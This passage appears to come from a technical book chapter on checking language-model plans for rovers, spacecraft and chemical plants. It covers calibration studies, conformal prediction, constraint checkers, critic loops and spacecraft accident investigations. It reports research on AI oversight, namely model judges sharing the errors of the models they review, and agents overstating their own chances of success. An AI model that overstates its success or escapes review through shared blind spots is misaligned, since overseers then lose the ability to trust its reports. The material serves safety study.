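### Calibration

A planner's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the planner is right. Suppose a planner gives 50 plans a 90% chance of being valid and another 50 a 60% chance. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second turn out to be valid, its confidence is calibrated. If only 30 of the first group (60%) and 20 of the second (40%) are valid, it is overconfident by 30 and 20 percentage points. The average gap of 25 points, or 0.25, is the *expected calibration error*.

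Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful. If half of all plans are valid, a planner that always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not help a reviewer find the invalid ones. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid plan has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The overconfident planner above scores 0.60.

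No one seems to have published measurements of how well language models' stated confidence tracks the validity of physical plans. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 software tasks, then had the same models inspect the finished work and estimate its chance of success.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
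|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely distinguished good work from bad. Estimates made before the work began did so slightly better than later ones, although the differences were too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution may anchor the later estimates. Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

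Instructing the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because the model lowered its estimates for good and bad work alike. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01, although such a correction fixes the average and can't identify which pieces of work are bad. For the other two models, estimates fell further on failed work than on successful work, which is more useful, but the evidence for this was weak.

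A planner's stated confidence could be more or less reliable for physical plans than for programs. Some physical limits are easier to check than a program's correctness, but the planner may have no data about others. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can also worsen after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Until someone tests a planner on plans like those it will produce in use, a reviewer has little reason to examine a plan less closely because the planner states 90% confidence.

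### KnowNo and the decision to ask for help

A robot can use a model's probabilities without assuming that they are calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this called KnowNo. In its example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an option not listed. The model then answers with a single letter, so the length of a step's description no longer distorts its probability.

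KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method, to decide which options to keep. Suppose engineers want the correct option to be kept at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 example scenarios and mark the correct option in each. For every scenario they calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and then take the 90th smallest result. If that value is 0.8, the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that option remains and the robot acts.

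The guarantee requires the new scenario to come from the same source as the examples. Its value of 1 − p is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 90% chance that it falls within the threshold and the robot keeps the correct option. This is true even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot will then tend to keep more options and ask for help more often. For a task with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. In the experiments, it needed 10–24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

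The guarantee covers which step the robot chooses, but not whether that step is physically possible. The "correct" option is the one that people marked as correct, and a separate controller turns it into movement. If the arm cannot lift the bowl, the robot can make the right choice and still fail. Similarly, a drive to the outcrop may be exactly what the scientists wanted and still leave the battery at 150 Wh. The labels could include feasibility, but only if the people who assign them can recognise an impossible step. The proof also assumes that the person who helps the robot chooses correctly.

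A 90% success rate would also be far too low for a limit that must never be broken. This method requires at least 999 labelled scenarios for a 99.9% guarantee, which would still describe an average over many situations rather than the safety of a particular drive. A rover team might be able to label 999 past decisions, but the guarantee would no longer hold once the rover reached ground unlike any in those examples.

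## Checking a plan against hard constraints

A rover team can find out whether a drive would take the battery below its minimum charge by adding up the energy each activity uses, without needing hundreds of labelled decisions. A constraint checker does this kind of check for every stated limit, and its result does not depend on the planner's confidence or on how the planner found the plan. The checker follows only one sequence of actions, whereas a planner may have to compare millions.

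A typical checker works as follows:

1. Read the plan, and reject it if an action is malformed or unknown.
2. Set the state to the machine's actual condition at the start.
3. Take the next action and test whether the current state allows it to begin.
4. Update the state with the action's effects.
5. Test every hard constraint over the whole of the action, not only at its end.
6. If a limit fails, report which one, when and by how much. Otherwise return to step 3.
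7. After the last action, test whether the plan has reached its goal.

### A battery that recovers too late

Suppose another rover has a 1,000 Wh battery that holds 700 Wh when the plan begins. The engineers have set a minimum charge of 400 Wh. Net power is what the solar panels supply minus what the rover uses.

| Activity | Minutes | Net power | Charge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat the motors | 0–60 | −100 W | 600 Wh |
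| Drive | 60–150 | −150 W | 375 Wh |
| Take photographs | 150–170 | 0 W | 375 Wh |
| Rest | 170–350 | +60 W | 555 Wh |

A check of the final state alone would pass this plan, which ends 155 Wh above the floor. A full replay shows that the charge drops to the 400 Wh floor at minute 140, after 80 minutes of driving, and keeps falling until the drive ends. It doesn't climb back to 400 Wh until minute 195. The checker should report that the plan breaks the battery floor at minute 140 and falls short by up to 25 Wh. An engineer can use those numbers to work out how much to shorten the drive, which wouldn't be possible if the checker reported only "invalid".

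The check also has to include the battery's capacity. If the plan had begun with six hours of rest, the sum would give 1,060 Wh, but the battery can hold only 1,000. Without that limit, the check would count 60 Wh that the rover could never use.

### Preconditions and changes during an action

VAL is the standard checker for plans written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, report first building it for a planning competition, where it validated several thousand plans. A PDDL description lists each action's preconditions, which must be true before the action starts, and its effects. A rover's drive action, for example, might require warm motors and a stowed arm, and would change the rover's position. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define a plan as valid only if the state allows every action when it is due and the final state satisfies the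 goal. For simple puzzles, a checker can be very short. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) only parses the actions and tests their preconditions and the goal.

Real activities take time, so PDDL also allows conditions that must hold throughout an action. VAL turns the plan into a chronological list of events. At each event, it first tests these conditions over the interval since the previous event. It then updates any quantity that has been changing before applying the new event's effects. VAL therefore detects a shortfall at minute 169 even if a recharge starts at minute 170.

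If several activities change the same quantity at once, VAL adds their rates. The resulting record of the quantity over time, called a resource profile, can reveal faults that no single activity has. If the rover's wiring can carry 200 W, a drive that draws 150 W and a heater that draws 100 W are each acceptable alone, but not at the same time.

In the battery example, net power is constant during each activity, so the charge follows a straight line and must be lowest at one end of the activity. Testing the two ends is enough. But sunlight changes through the day. Suppose a rover holds 450 Wh in the morning and is losing a net 60 W, and strengthening sunlight steadily turns this into a net gain of 60 W over five hours. After t hours its charge is 450 − 60t + 12t² Wh. The charge is 450 Wh at both ends but only 375 Wh in the middle, and it is below a 400 Wh floor for almost three hours.

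VAL handles such curves by solving for the times when they cross the limit. This works for polynomials and some exponential functions, but more complicated equations need numerical approximation. Howey and colleagues needed these methods for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charge depended on sunlight and on several overlapping activities. VAL could identify the periods when the planned activities would pull the charge below its minimum.

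VAL can also give advice on what has to change. If a factory machine has many preconditions for starting and fails only because nobody has switched it on, VAL's advice is to make that one condition true. It doesn't choose an action that would do so or test whether that action would disturb the rest of the plan. This advice should usually be shorter than MAPGEN's explanations, because it only has to cover why one plan fails at one moment, whereas MAPGEN's explanations had to cover why no arrangement would work.

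### Timing and negative cycles

The rover's plan also has a timing fault. An orbiter will pass overhead at minute 160 to collect the photographs, so the rover must have finished taking them by then. Preheating, driving and imaging, done in sequence, take 170 minutes. Anyone can find this fault by adding three durations, but a real plan may have hundreds of activities and many limits on the time between them.

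Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, give a general test. It applies to what they call a simple temporal problem, in which every constraint limits the gap between two moments to a single range. (MAPGEN's heater and panorama formed a problem of this kind.) Every such constraint can take the form tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ a. Let t₀ be the start of preheating, and let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the ends of preheating, driving and imaging. The constraints are then:

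- t₃ − t₀ ≤ 160 (everything fits before the orbiter's pass)
- t₂ − t₃ ≤ −20 (imaging takes at least 20 minutes)
- t₁ − t₂ ≤ −90 (driving takes at least 90 minutes)
- t₀ − t₁ ≤ −60 (preheating takes at least 60 minutes)

Each constraint can be drawn as an arrow in a graph, from moment i to moment j with length a. These four arrows form a loop from t₀ to t₃ and back through t₂ and t₁. Adding the four inequalities cancels the left-hand sides and gives 0 ≤ −10, which is impossible. A loop with a negative total length is called a negative cycle, and it proves that no schedule exists.

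Conversely, if there is no negative cycle, every event has a shortest distance from the starting moment. Scheduling each event at that distance satisfies every constraint, because the shortest route to j can't be longer than the shortest route to i plus the arrow from i to j. This schedule puts every event at its latest possible time, and the shortest distances back to the starting moment give the earliest times. Standard shortest-path algorithms can calculate all these distances quickly.

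A negative cycle is a stronger result than a failed battery replay, which rejects only one schedule. The cycle shows that no schedule can satisfy all four constraints, so moving the start times won't help. It also shows which constraints conflict and by how much. The team must free up ten minutes or wait for a later pass.

Cutting the drive to 80 minutes removes both faults. The charge falls to exactly 400 Wh and the photographs finish at exactly minute 160, so the loop sums to zero. A checker should accept this plan, since it breaks neither limit. But one more minute of driving or one more watt of drain would make it invalid, whereas a 70-minute drive would leave 25 Wh and ten minutes to spare. A checker is therefore more useful if it also reports how close an accepted plan comes to each limit.

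The test is quick only when each constraint is a single range. Dechter and colleagues give the example of a man who travels to work either by car, in 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, in at least 60. Each such choice doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 of them could produce more than a million. Checking a finished plan is much easier than making one, partly because the planner has already chosen among these alternatives.

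### Soundness, completeness and false rejections

A checker is *sound* if every plan it accepts satisfies all the stated constraints. It is *complete* if it accepts every plan that satisfies them. (For a planner, as Corrêa and colleagues explain, soundness means producing only valid plans, and completeness means finding a plan whenever one exists.) The check of the battery's final state is unsound because it accepts the 90-minute drive. A checker that assumed a worst-case drain of 180 W for every drive would be sound but incomplete, because it would predict 390 Wh after the 70-minute drive and reject a plan that meets both limits at the expected drain.

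Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects every plan is sound. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 plans break a limit, and that a checker rejects all 50 along with 10% of the valid plans. Of its 145 rejections, 95, or about two-thirds, would be mistaken. Reviewers who discovered this would have good reason to doubt the next rejection, even if it was correct.

A false acceptance can destroy a parked rover, which is usually much worse than losing a day's driving to a false rejection. False rejections matter more in a chemical plant where a pump has already failed, because rejecting a good remedy lets the fault develop.

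Both properties are relative to the constraints and figures in the checker's description, which may be wrong. Writing the description takes skill, and language models can't yet reliably replace the people who do it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that PDDL descriptions written by language models usually have correct syntax, but that only 24.8–34.2% had the correct meaning on one benchmark. People can also interpret the planning language differently. Howey and colleagues point out that a proof of a planner's soundness depends on how its authors interpret PDDL, so a shared validator serves partly to make everyone use the same interpretation.

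### The LLM-Modulo loop

A checker can stop a bad plan, and its report can also help the planner correct it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop built on this idea. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of programs called critics test it. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

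Hard critics test constraints with tools such as VAL, resource sums or a simulator. Soft critics judge preferences such as style, and may be language models. Feedback from either kind can be a rejection, a single fault, a list of every fault or a suggested correction. Any plan that leaves the loop has passed all the hard critics, so the system is as sound as those critics are, even if the model's first guesses were poor. Its completeness depends on the model, because the critics can only accept plans that the model proposes.

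People help build the critics' models and clarify what each problem requires, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the repeated prompting, which would take too much of their time. A person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may also be supplying the answer without realising it. (This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) The paper compares the critics to the specialists in NASA mission planning, each of whom can at most say that they have no objection to a plan.

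The early results were good on familiar puzzles. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages. Success was only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. In the 2023 study that Samani and Atkeson describe, feedback from a validator raised the number of valid Blocksworld plans from GPT-4 from 40 to 88 out of 100. When GPT-4 judged and revised its own plans instead, only 55 were valid. Critics also improved results on a travel-planning test about sixfold, but one of the starting success rates was 0.7%, so a large relative gain could still leave most requests unsolved.

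Kambhampati and colleagues' broader argument, that language models cannot plan by themselves, has not held up. Without tools or feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks than the best conventional planner did. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231 of 360 tasks. Given no example, GPT-4 had solved one of 600 problems in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names. Gemini often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which may have helped, but it did nearly as well as it had with the original names on the four puzzle types it never recognised.

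Outside help now improves some models' success rates much more than others'. La Malfa and colleagues had language models write formal descriptions of problems, then used a conventional planner to search for solutions. With the planner, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four PlanBench sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it already solved nearly every problem alone. Kambhampati and colleagues consider writing these descriptions too narrow a role for a language model.

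The loop's guarantee is still valuable when the model is good, because even the best language model can produce an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL earlier, making its result part of a model's training. A model trained this way should produce plans that pass VAL more often, but the training gives it no information about limits missing from the description VAL checks against.

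*From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for satellite networks. A language model turns an operator's request into an objective for a network controller. A program that calculates orbits rejects drafts that conflict with the times when satellites are visible, and the model revises them, usually within two rounds. If a problem remains, the system alerts a person and provides the model's reasoning and the simulation evidence. The network was a simulation of 350 satellites.

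### Language models as judges of plans

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models cannot check plans. GPT-4 accepted most invalid plans, which supported their claim at the time. If it had checked all 100 plans in the 2023 Blocksworld study, it would have stopped only seven invalid ones.

Later models are far better. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on short plans from PlanBench. In one condition, the model judged whether each plan was valid. In the other, it translated the plan into a formal model, and NuSMV, a conventional program that tests such models exhaustively, determined whether the plan was valid.

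| Method | Plans left undecided | Correct answers on the rest | Valid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 93.3% |

When judging plans directly, GPT-4o mostly made the opposite mistake from GPT-4, rejecting about a third of the valid plans. A judge's bias can therefore reverse from one model to the next, so a team that changes models would have to measure it again. We can infer from the figures for GPT-5 that it accepted roughly one invalid plan in 200. That is an excellent rate for a judge, but a judge that accepts any invalid plans is unsound, and the plans involved no batteries or other continuously changing quantities. There is little reason to accept even this error rate for a limit that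 a program can calculate exactly.

The formal method did worse because the models made mistakes translating the plans. Some of GPT-5's translations passed NuSMV's test without fully representing the original plan, so NuSMV, though exact, checked the wrong plan. This problem largely disappears when the planner writes its commands in a fixed format that the checker can read directly, as Claude did for Perseverance.

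*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) tries to reduce such errors by using separate models. One instance of Claude writes a mission for a farm robot from a user's request, while another writes a formal statement of what the user asked for. A conventional program called SPIN then tests whether the mission satisfies the statement. The two instances agree beforehand only on the number of tasks, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing even trivial information biased them. A model from a different company, or a person, looks at sample missions that the formal statement would permit and decides whether they match the request. SPIN's test is exhaustive, but it relies on the formal statement, which only another language model has checked unless a person reviews the sample missions.

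### OperAItor

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) studied what happens when a checker blocks an action that a machine needs, which puzzles can't show. It used a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Each of the 20 scenarios introduced one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leak or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop.

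A language model could propose up to three commands at a time, such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed. It had no power to bypass the plant's protective shutdown system. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of validating its proposals:

- **No validation:** the software confirms only that the plant can accept the commands.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
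- **Digital twin:** a simulation predicts the next 30 minutes and looks for an action that restores normal operation. If none does, it can choose the best partial remedy, provided that it beats doing nothing.
- **Rule checks:** a program tests whether the proposal cites genuine evidence, addresses a known hazard, follows procedure and stays within the agent's authority.
- **Rule checks and projection:** the same rules apply, and a 30-minute simulation then rejects any action that would cross a protective limit or greatly reduce the safety margin.

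The rule checks are deterministic but don't predict physical effects, so they are more like inspecting a work permit than replaying a plan. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

| Model | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | Rule checks | Rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
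| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In their summary, Vyas and Mercangöz report that validated agents reduced the number of stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 for the three stronger models. The agents themselves account for most of this reduction, because those models had only 7 stops without any validation. Adding validation changed the result by between two fewer stops and one more. Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so differences this small could be chance.

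Validation seemed to help GPT-5 nano more in a separate set of runs, in which it could act every five minutes while a fault persisted. The digital twin and the rule checks each cut the stops from nine to five. Frequent decisions give an agent more chances to do harm, which may be why validation helped more. But these runs also used a different method of diagnosing faults and gave the agent different feedback, so the cause is unclear.

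In one scenario from these runs, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, and the unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level. The controller then withdrew liquid faster, and the plant stopped at about minute 23, compared with minute 46 when no agent intervened. Every command was within its permitted range. The digital twin instead chose a lower feed rate and a higher temperature at the top of the column, which reduced the demand on the drum and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

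Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, improved the most, going from 13 stops without validation to seven with the rule checks. Blocking bad actions was probably not the main reason. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unvalidated model did nothing, while the version with rule checks started the spare pump within two and a half minutes, which a filter alone could not have made it do. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required form, which asks for evidence, a hazard and a procedure, and the feedback on rejected attempts may have guided the model towards a useful command. They cannot isolate the cause, because the rule-check version also used a language model to prepare the plan.

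The judge made Llama's results worse, with 15 stops. It also did harm in GPT-5 nano's repeated decisions, where it approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. A judge that uses the same model as the planner may share its mistakes. But all four models are small, so we can't tell from these results how a model as capable as GPT-5 would perform as a judge in the same plant.

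Adding the projection to the rule checks produced two more stops for both Llama and GPT-5 nano in the main runs. Chance could explain this too, but so could the projection's design. It rejects any action that leads to a protective limit within 30 minutes, even if doing nothing would reach the limit sooner. The digital twin can accept an action that only delays reaching the limit. A checker for a plant already in trouble should therefore compare each proposal with doing nothing, as well as test it against fixed limits.

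Validation also takes time. The simulated plant paused while the agents and validators worked, but a real one would keep running. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' computer. One of the pump failures stops the plant about 415 seconds after it begins, so a correct decision could easily have come too late. GPT-5 nano with the rule checks took 28 seconds.

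Unlike any real twin, the digital twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, including faults and internal conditions that real instruments might measure badly or not at all. Even so, it produced no fewer stops than the unvalidated agent for three of the four models in the main runs. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test a twin whose equations or starting conditions differed from the plant's.

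## Errors that pass the constraint check

OperAItor's digital twin matched its plant exactly, but no real spacecraft team has a simulation that good. A constraint checker depends on its inputs too, so "passed" means only that a plan satisfies the limits that someone wrote down, evaluated with the values that someone entered. A missing constraint or a wrong parameter misleads the checker just as it misleads a planner. Even if every limit is present and correct, two other kinds of error remain. For a rover that must never tilt by more than 20 degrees, they could look like this:

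- A wrong starting state: the rover is three metres east of where its team believes it is, so a route that looks level on the map runs along a crater wall.
- A simulation that differs from the real system: the limit and position are correct, but the real suspension sinks further on one side than the simulated one.

The spacecraft Mars Observer had a problem of the second kind. It repeatedly lost its orientation reference, which NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1994) attributes partly to gyroscope noise values from in-house tests. Two later investigations, of the satellite Hitomi and the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor, describe how errors in data and limits got past successive safeguards.

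### Hitomi

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016. It broke apart on 26 March, before regular observations had begun. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations, though JAXA had to estimate what happened while the spacecraft was out of contact.

The satellite used two instruments to work out where it was pointing. A gyroscope unit measured how fast it was turning, and the software added up those readings to get an angle. A constant error in the readings, called a bias, adds up too, so a bias of 0.01 degrees per second becomes an error of 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. A star tracker gave the true direction by observing stars. A program called a Kalman filter compared this direction with the calculated angle and estimated the bias, so that the software could subtract it.

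Early on 26 March, Hitomi turned towards a new target. At about 04:10 Japan time, when the Earth no longer blocked the star tracker's view, the filter restarted. Engineers had set it to respond strongly to new data after a restart, because a quick result left more time for observing. The bias estimate therefore overshot briefly after each turn, and further star-tracker data normally brought it back down. This time the tracker lost its stars almost immediately, so the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. JAXA thinks the tracker probably lost them because too few bright stars met a threshold that engineers had left at its default and planned to adjust later.

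Hitomi's software now calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. The reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a satellite, compensated for this and made Hitomi rotate. The star tracker was working again by about 04:14 and its readings were correct, but the software discarded any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, a gap that size develops in less than three minutes. The engineers had added the one-degree limit to filter out noise from the tracker and expected people on the ground to handle unusual cases.

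Hitomi also had a check that should have put the satellite into safe mode if it turned too far from the Sun. The check calculated the Sun angle from the faulty estimate, so it did not trigger, even though the real angle had reached about 123 degrees by the last contact. A separate Sun sensor could have measured the angle independently, but it was accurate only within 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed 30. JAXA left it out of the check to avoid needless safe modes. Engineers had also considered an automatic response for when a star tracker's data went unused, but they left this to the ground staff and did not explain the procedure well enough.

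Ground stations received data from Hitomi at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. Its orientation and temperatures were abnormal each time, but according to JAXA nobody assessed the orientation problem. Meanwhile, the wheels were spinning faster because the magnetic devices that should have slowed them relied on the same wrong estimate. When the wheels reached their limit, the satellite switched to its last fallback, a safe mode that used thrusters to stop any rotation and find the Sun.

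The thrusters made the rotation worse because JAXA had sent Hitomi a faulty table of control values four weeks earlier. The satellite had extended a long boom in orbit, which changed its balance, so the thrusters needed new values. The plans written before launch did not cover updating them. An operator at a support company copied numbers from one program into another that required negative numbers to be entered as positive. The operator had never done this before, had no manual, and left the minus signs in.

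JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified numbers. To produce a negative rotation about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 units of time, which makes the four firing times (0, 100, 0, 100). With the minus signs left in, they became (0, −100, 0, −100). The software then subtracted the smallest value from all four to save fuel, which gave (100, 0, 100, 0). Thrusters 1 and 3 fired instead and pushed the satellite the opposite way. A command to slow a positive rotation therefore sped it up, until the solar panels broke off.

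A simulator was available to test the new values. One operator asked another to run it but didn't explain that the thruster values needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that anyone had run the test. When investigators later simulated the faulty values, the simulated satellite spun fast enough to break, so the test would very probably have revealed the error.

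### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 because of an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy. Its preliminary report, *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), explains that the orbiter had two redundant control systems with matching parameters. In September 2005, operators updated an antenna angle in both systems but entered it with slightly different precision in each. They later noticed the mismatch, and in June 2006 they sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar arrays' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

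Nothing went wrong for five months. A NASA official quoted by SpaceNews said an array hit its mechanical stop only as the geometry changed. On 2 November, a routine command to move the arrays set off the rest of the sequence.

| Event | Safeguard | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| The team sends the correction to the wrong addresses | Upload procedures, which the team followed | The procedures were not thorough enough to catch the error |
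| The wrong values stay in memory for five months | Periodic parameter reviews | The team did not carry out the reviews that NASA's board considered necessary |
| A solar array drives against its stop | Software limits on its movement | The June upload had disabled them |
| The orbiter turns to an emergency orientation | Fault protection for a stuck array | The array was not stuck, and the new orientation exposed a battery to the Sun |
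| The battery overheats | Protection against overcharging | The software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging the battery |
| The other battery runs down | Intervention from Earth | The antenna pointed away from Earth |

The controllers had one brief contact with the orbiter after the array hit its stop. The orbiter sent numerous alarms, but its data indicated that the array was moving freely on backup hardware and that there was no immediate danger. The controllers called in engineers at once. When they tried to make contact again two hours later, they found no signal. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.

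NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the emergency response did not check whether the new orientation was thermally safe. This error was a missing constraint, whereas the June upload had introduced wrong parameters. The spacecraft might have survived either error alone. Working limits would have kept the array off its stop, and a correctly pointed antenna would have given controllers a chance to respond to the overheating.

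### What carries over to automated planners

Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in September 1999, is the best-known case of a wrong value in a correctly formatted file. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), ground software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds its specification required. The navigation software therefore underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter should have passed 226 km above Mars and could have survived at 80 km, but it passed at about 57 km.

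People, not automated planners, made the errors in all three cases. Some of the causes, such as a rushed operator and an unclear spoken request, may not apply to software. The three losses also provide little evidence about how often checks fail, because accident boards don't investigate the errors that a check catches.

In each case, other programs later treated the wrong values as correct. A planner that used Hitomi's thruster table would have planned for a satellite that responded in the opposite way to the real one, and a checker using the same table would have accepted its plans. Automated planners can also make these mistakes themselves. Kimi's reversed camera tilt in AstroAgentBench was also a sign error, and it passed the verifier.

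### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a planner, a checker and a simulator all read a rover's tilt limit from one file, and someone mistakenly changes the limit from 20 to 25 degrees. The planner proposes a route that tilts the rover by 23 degrees, the checker accepts it and the simulator reports no violation. A reviewer who sees three programs agree may take this as strong evidence that the route is safe, although all three used the same wrong limit.

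Errors that several safeguards share can greatly increase risk. If three safeguards each miss 10% of bad plans and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if 1% of bad plans come from a shared data error that none of the safeguards can detect, the share that all three miss rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would reduce this only to about 1.0%, while halving the number of shared errors would reduce it to 0.6%. A team with several checks should therefore usually look for what they have in common before adding another.

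Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that programs written by different people can also share mistakes. They were testing the idea that several teams could each write a program for the same task and let the majority decide each answer. This works best if the programs fail independently, in which case two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million.

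Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

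Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so separating the teams geographically didn't prevent the overlap.

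Some of the shared faults were errors of reasoning. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They did not think that ambiguities in the specification caused the shared faults.

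The researchers cautioned that their result came from one small program and showed only that majority voting might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Forty-eight of their programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Using different programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 coincident failures within each of the three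 languages, which suggests that largely the same inputs caused failures in all three.

Voting seems to help more when the programs come from a mix of models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that improvement.

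Using one language model to review another's plan calls for caution because both may make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. More capable models make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them. Neither study tested plans for physical systems.

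Two models can agree because both are right or because both have made the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes a way to detect some of these shared mistakes without knowing the correct answer. The test presents each model with two opposite claims, such as "the route always stays below 20 degrees" and "the route reaches 20 degrees or more at some point". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't detect an error that both models apply consistently.

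### Remedies and their costs

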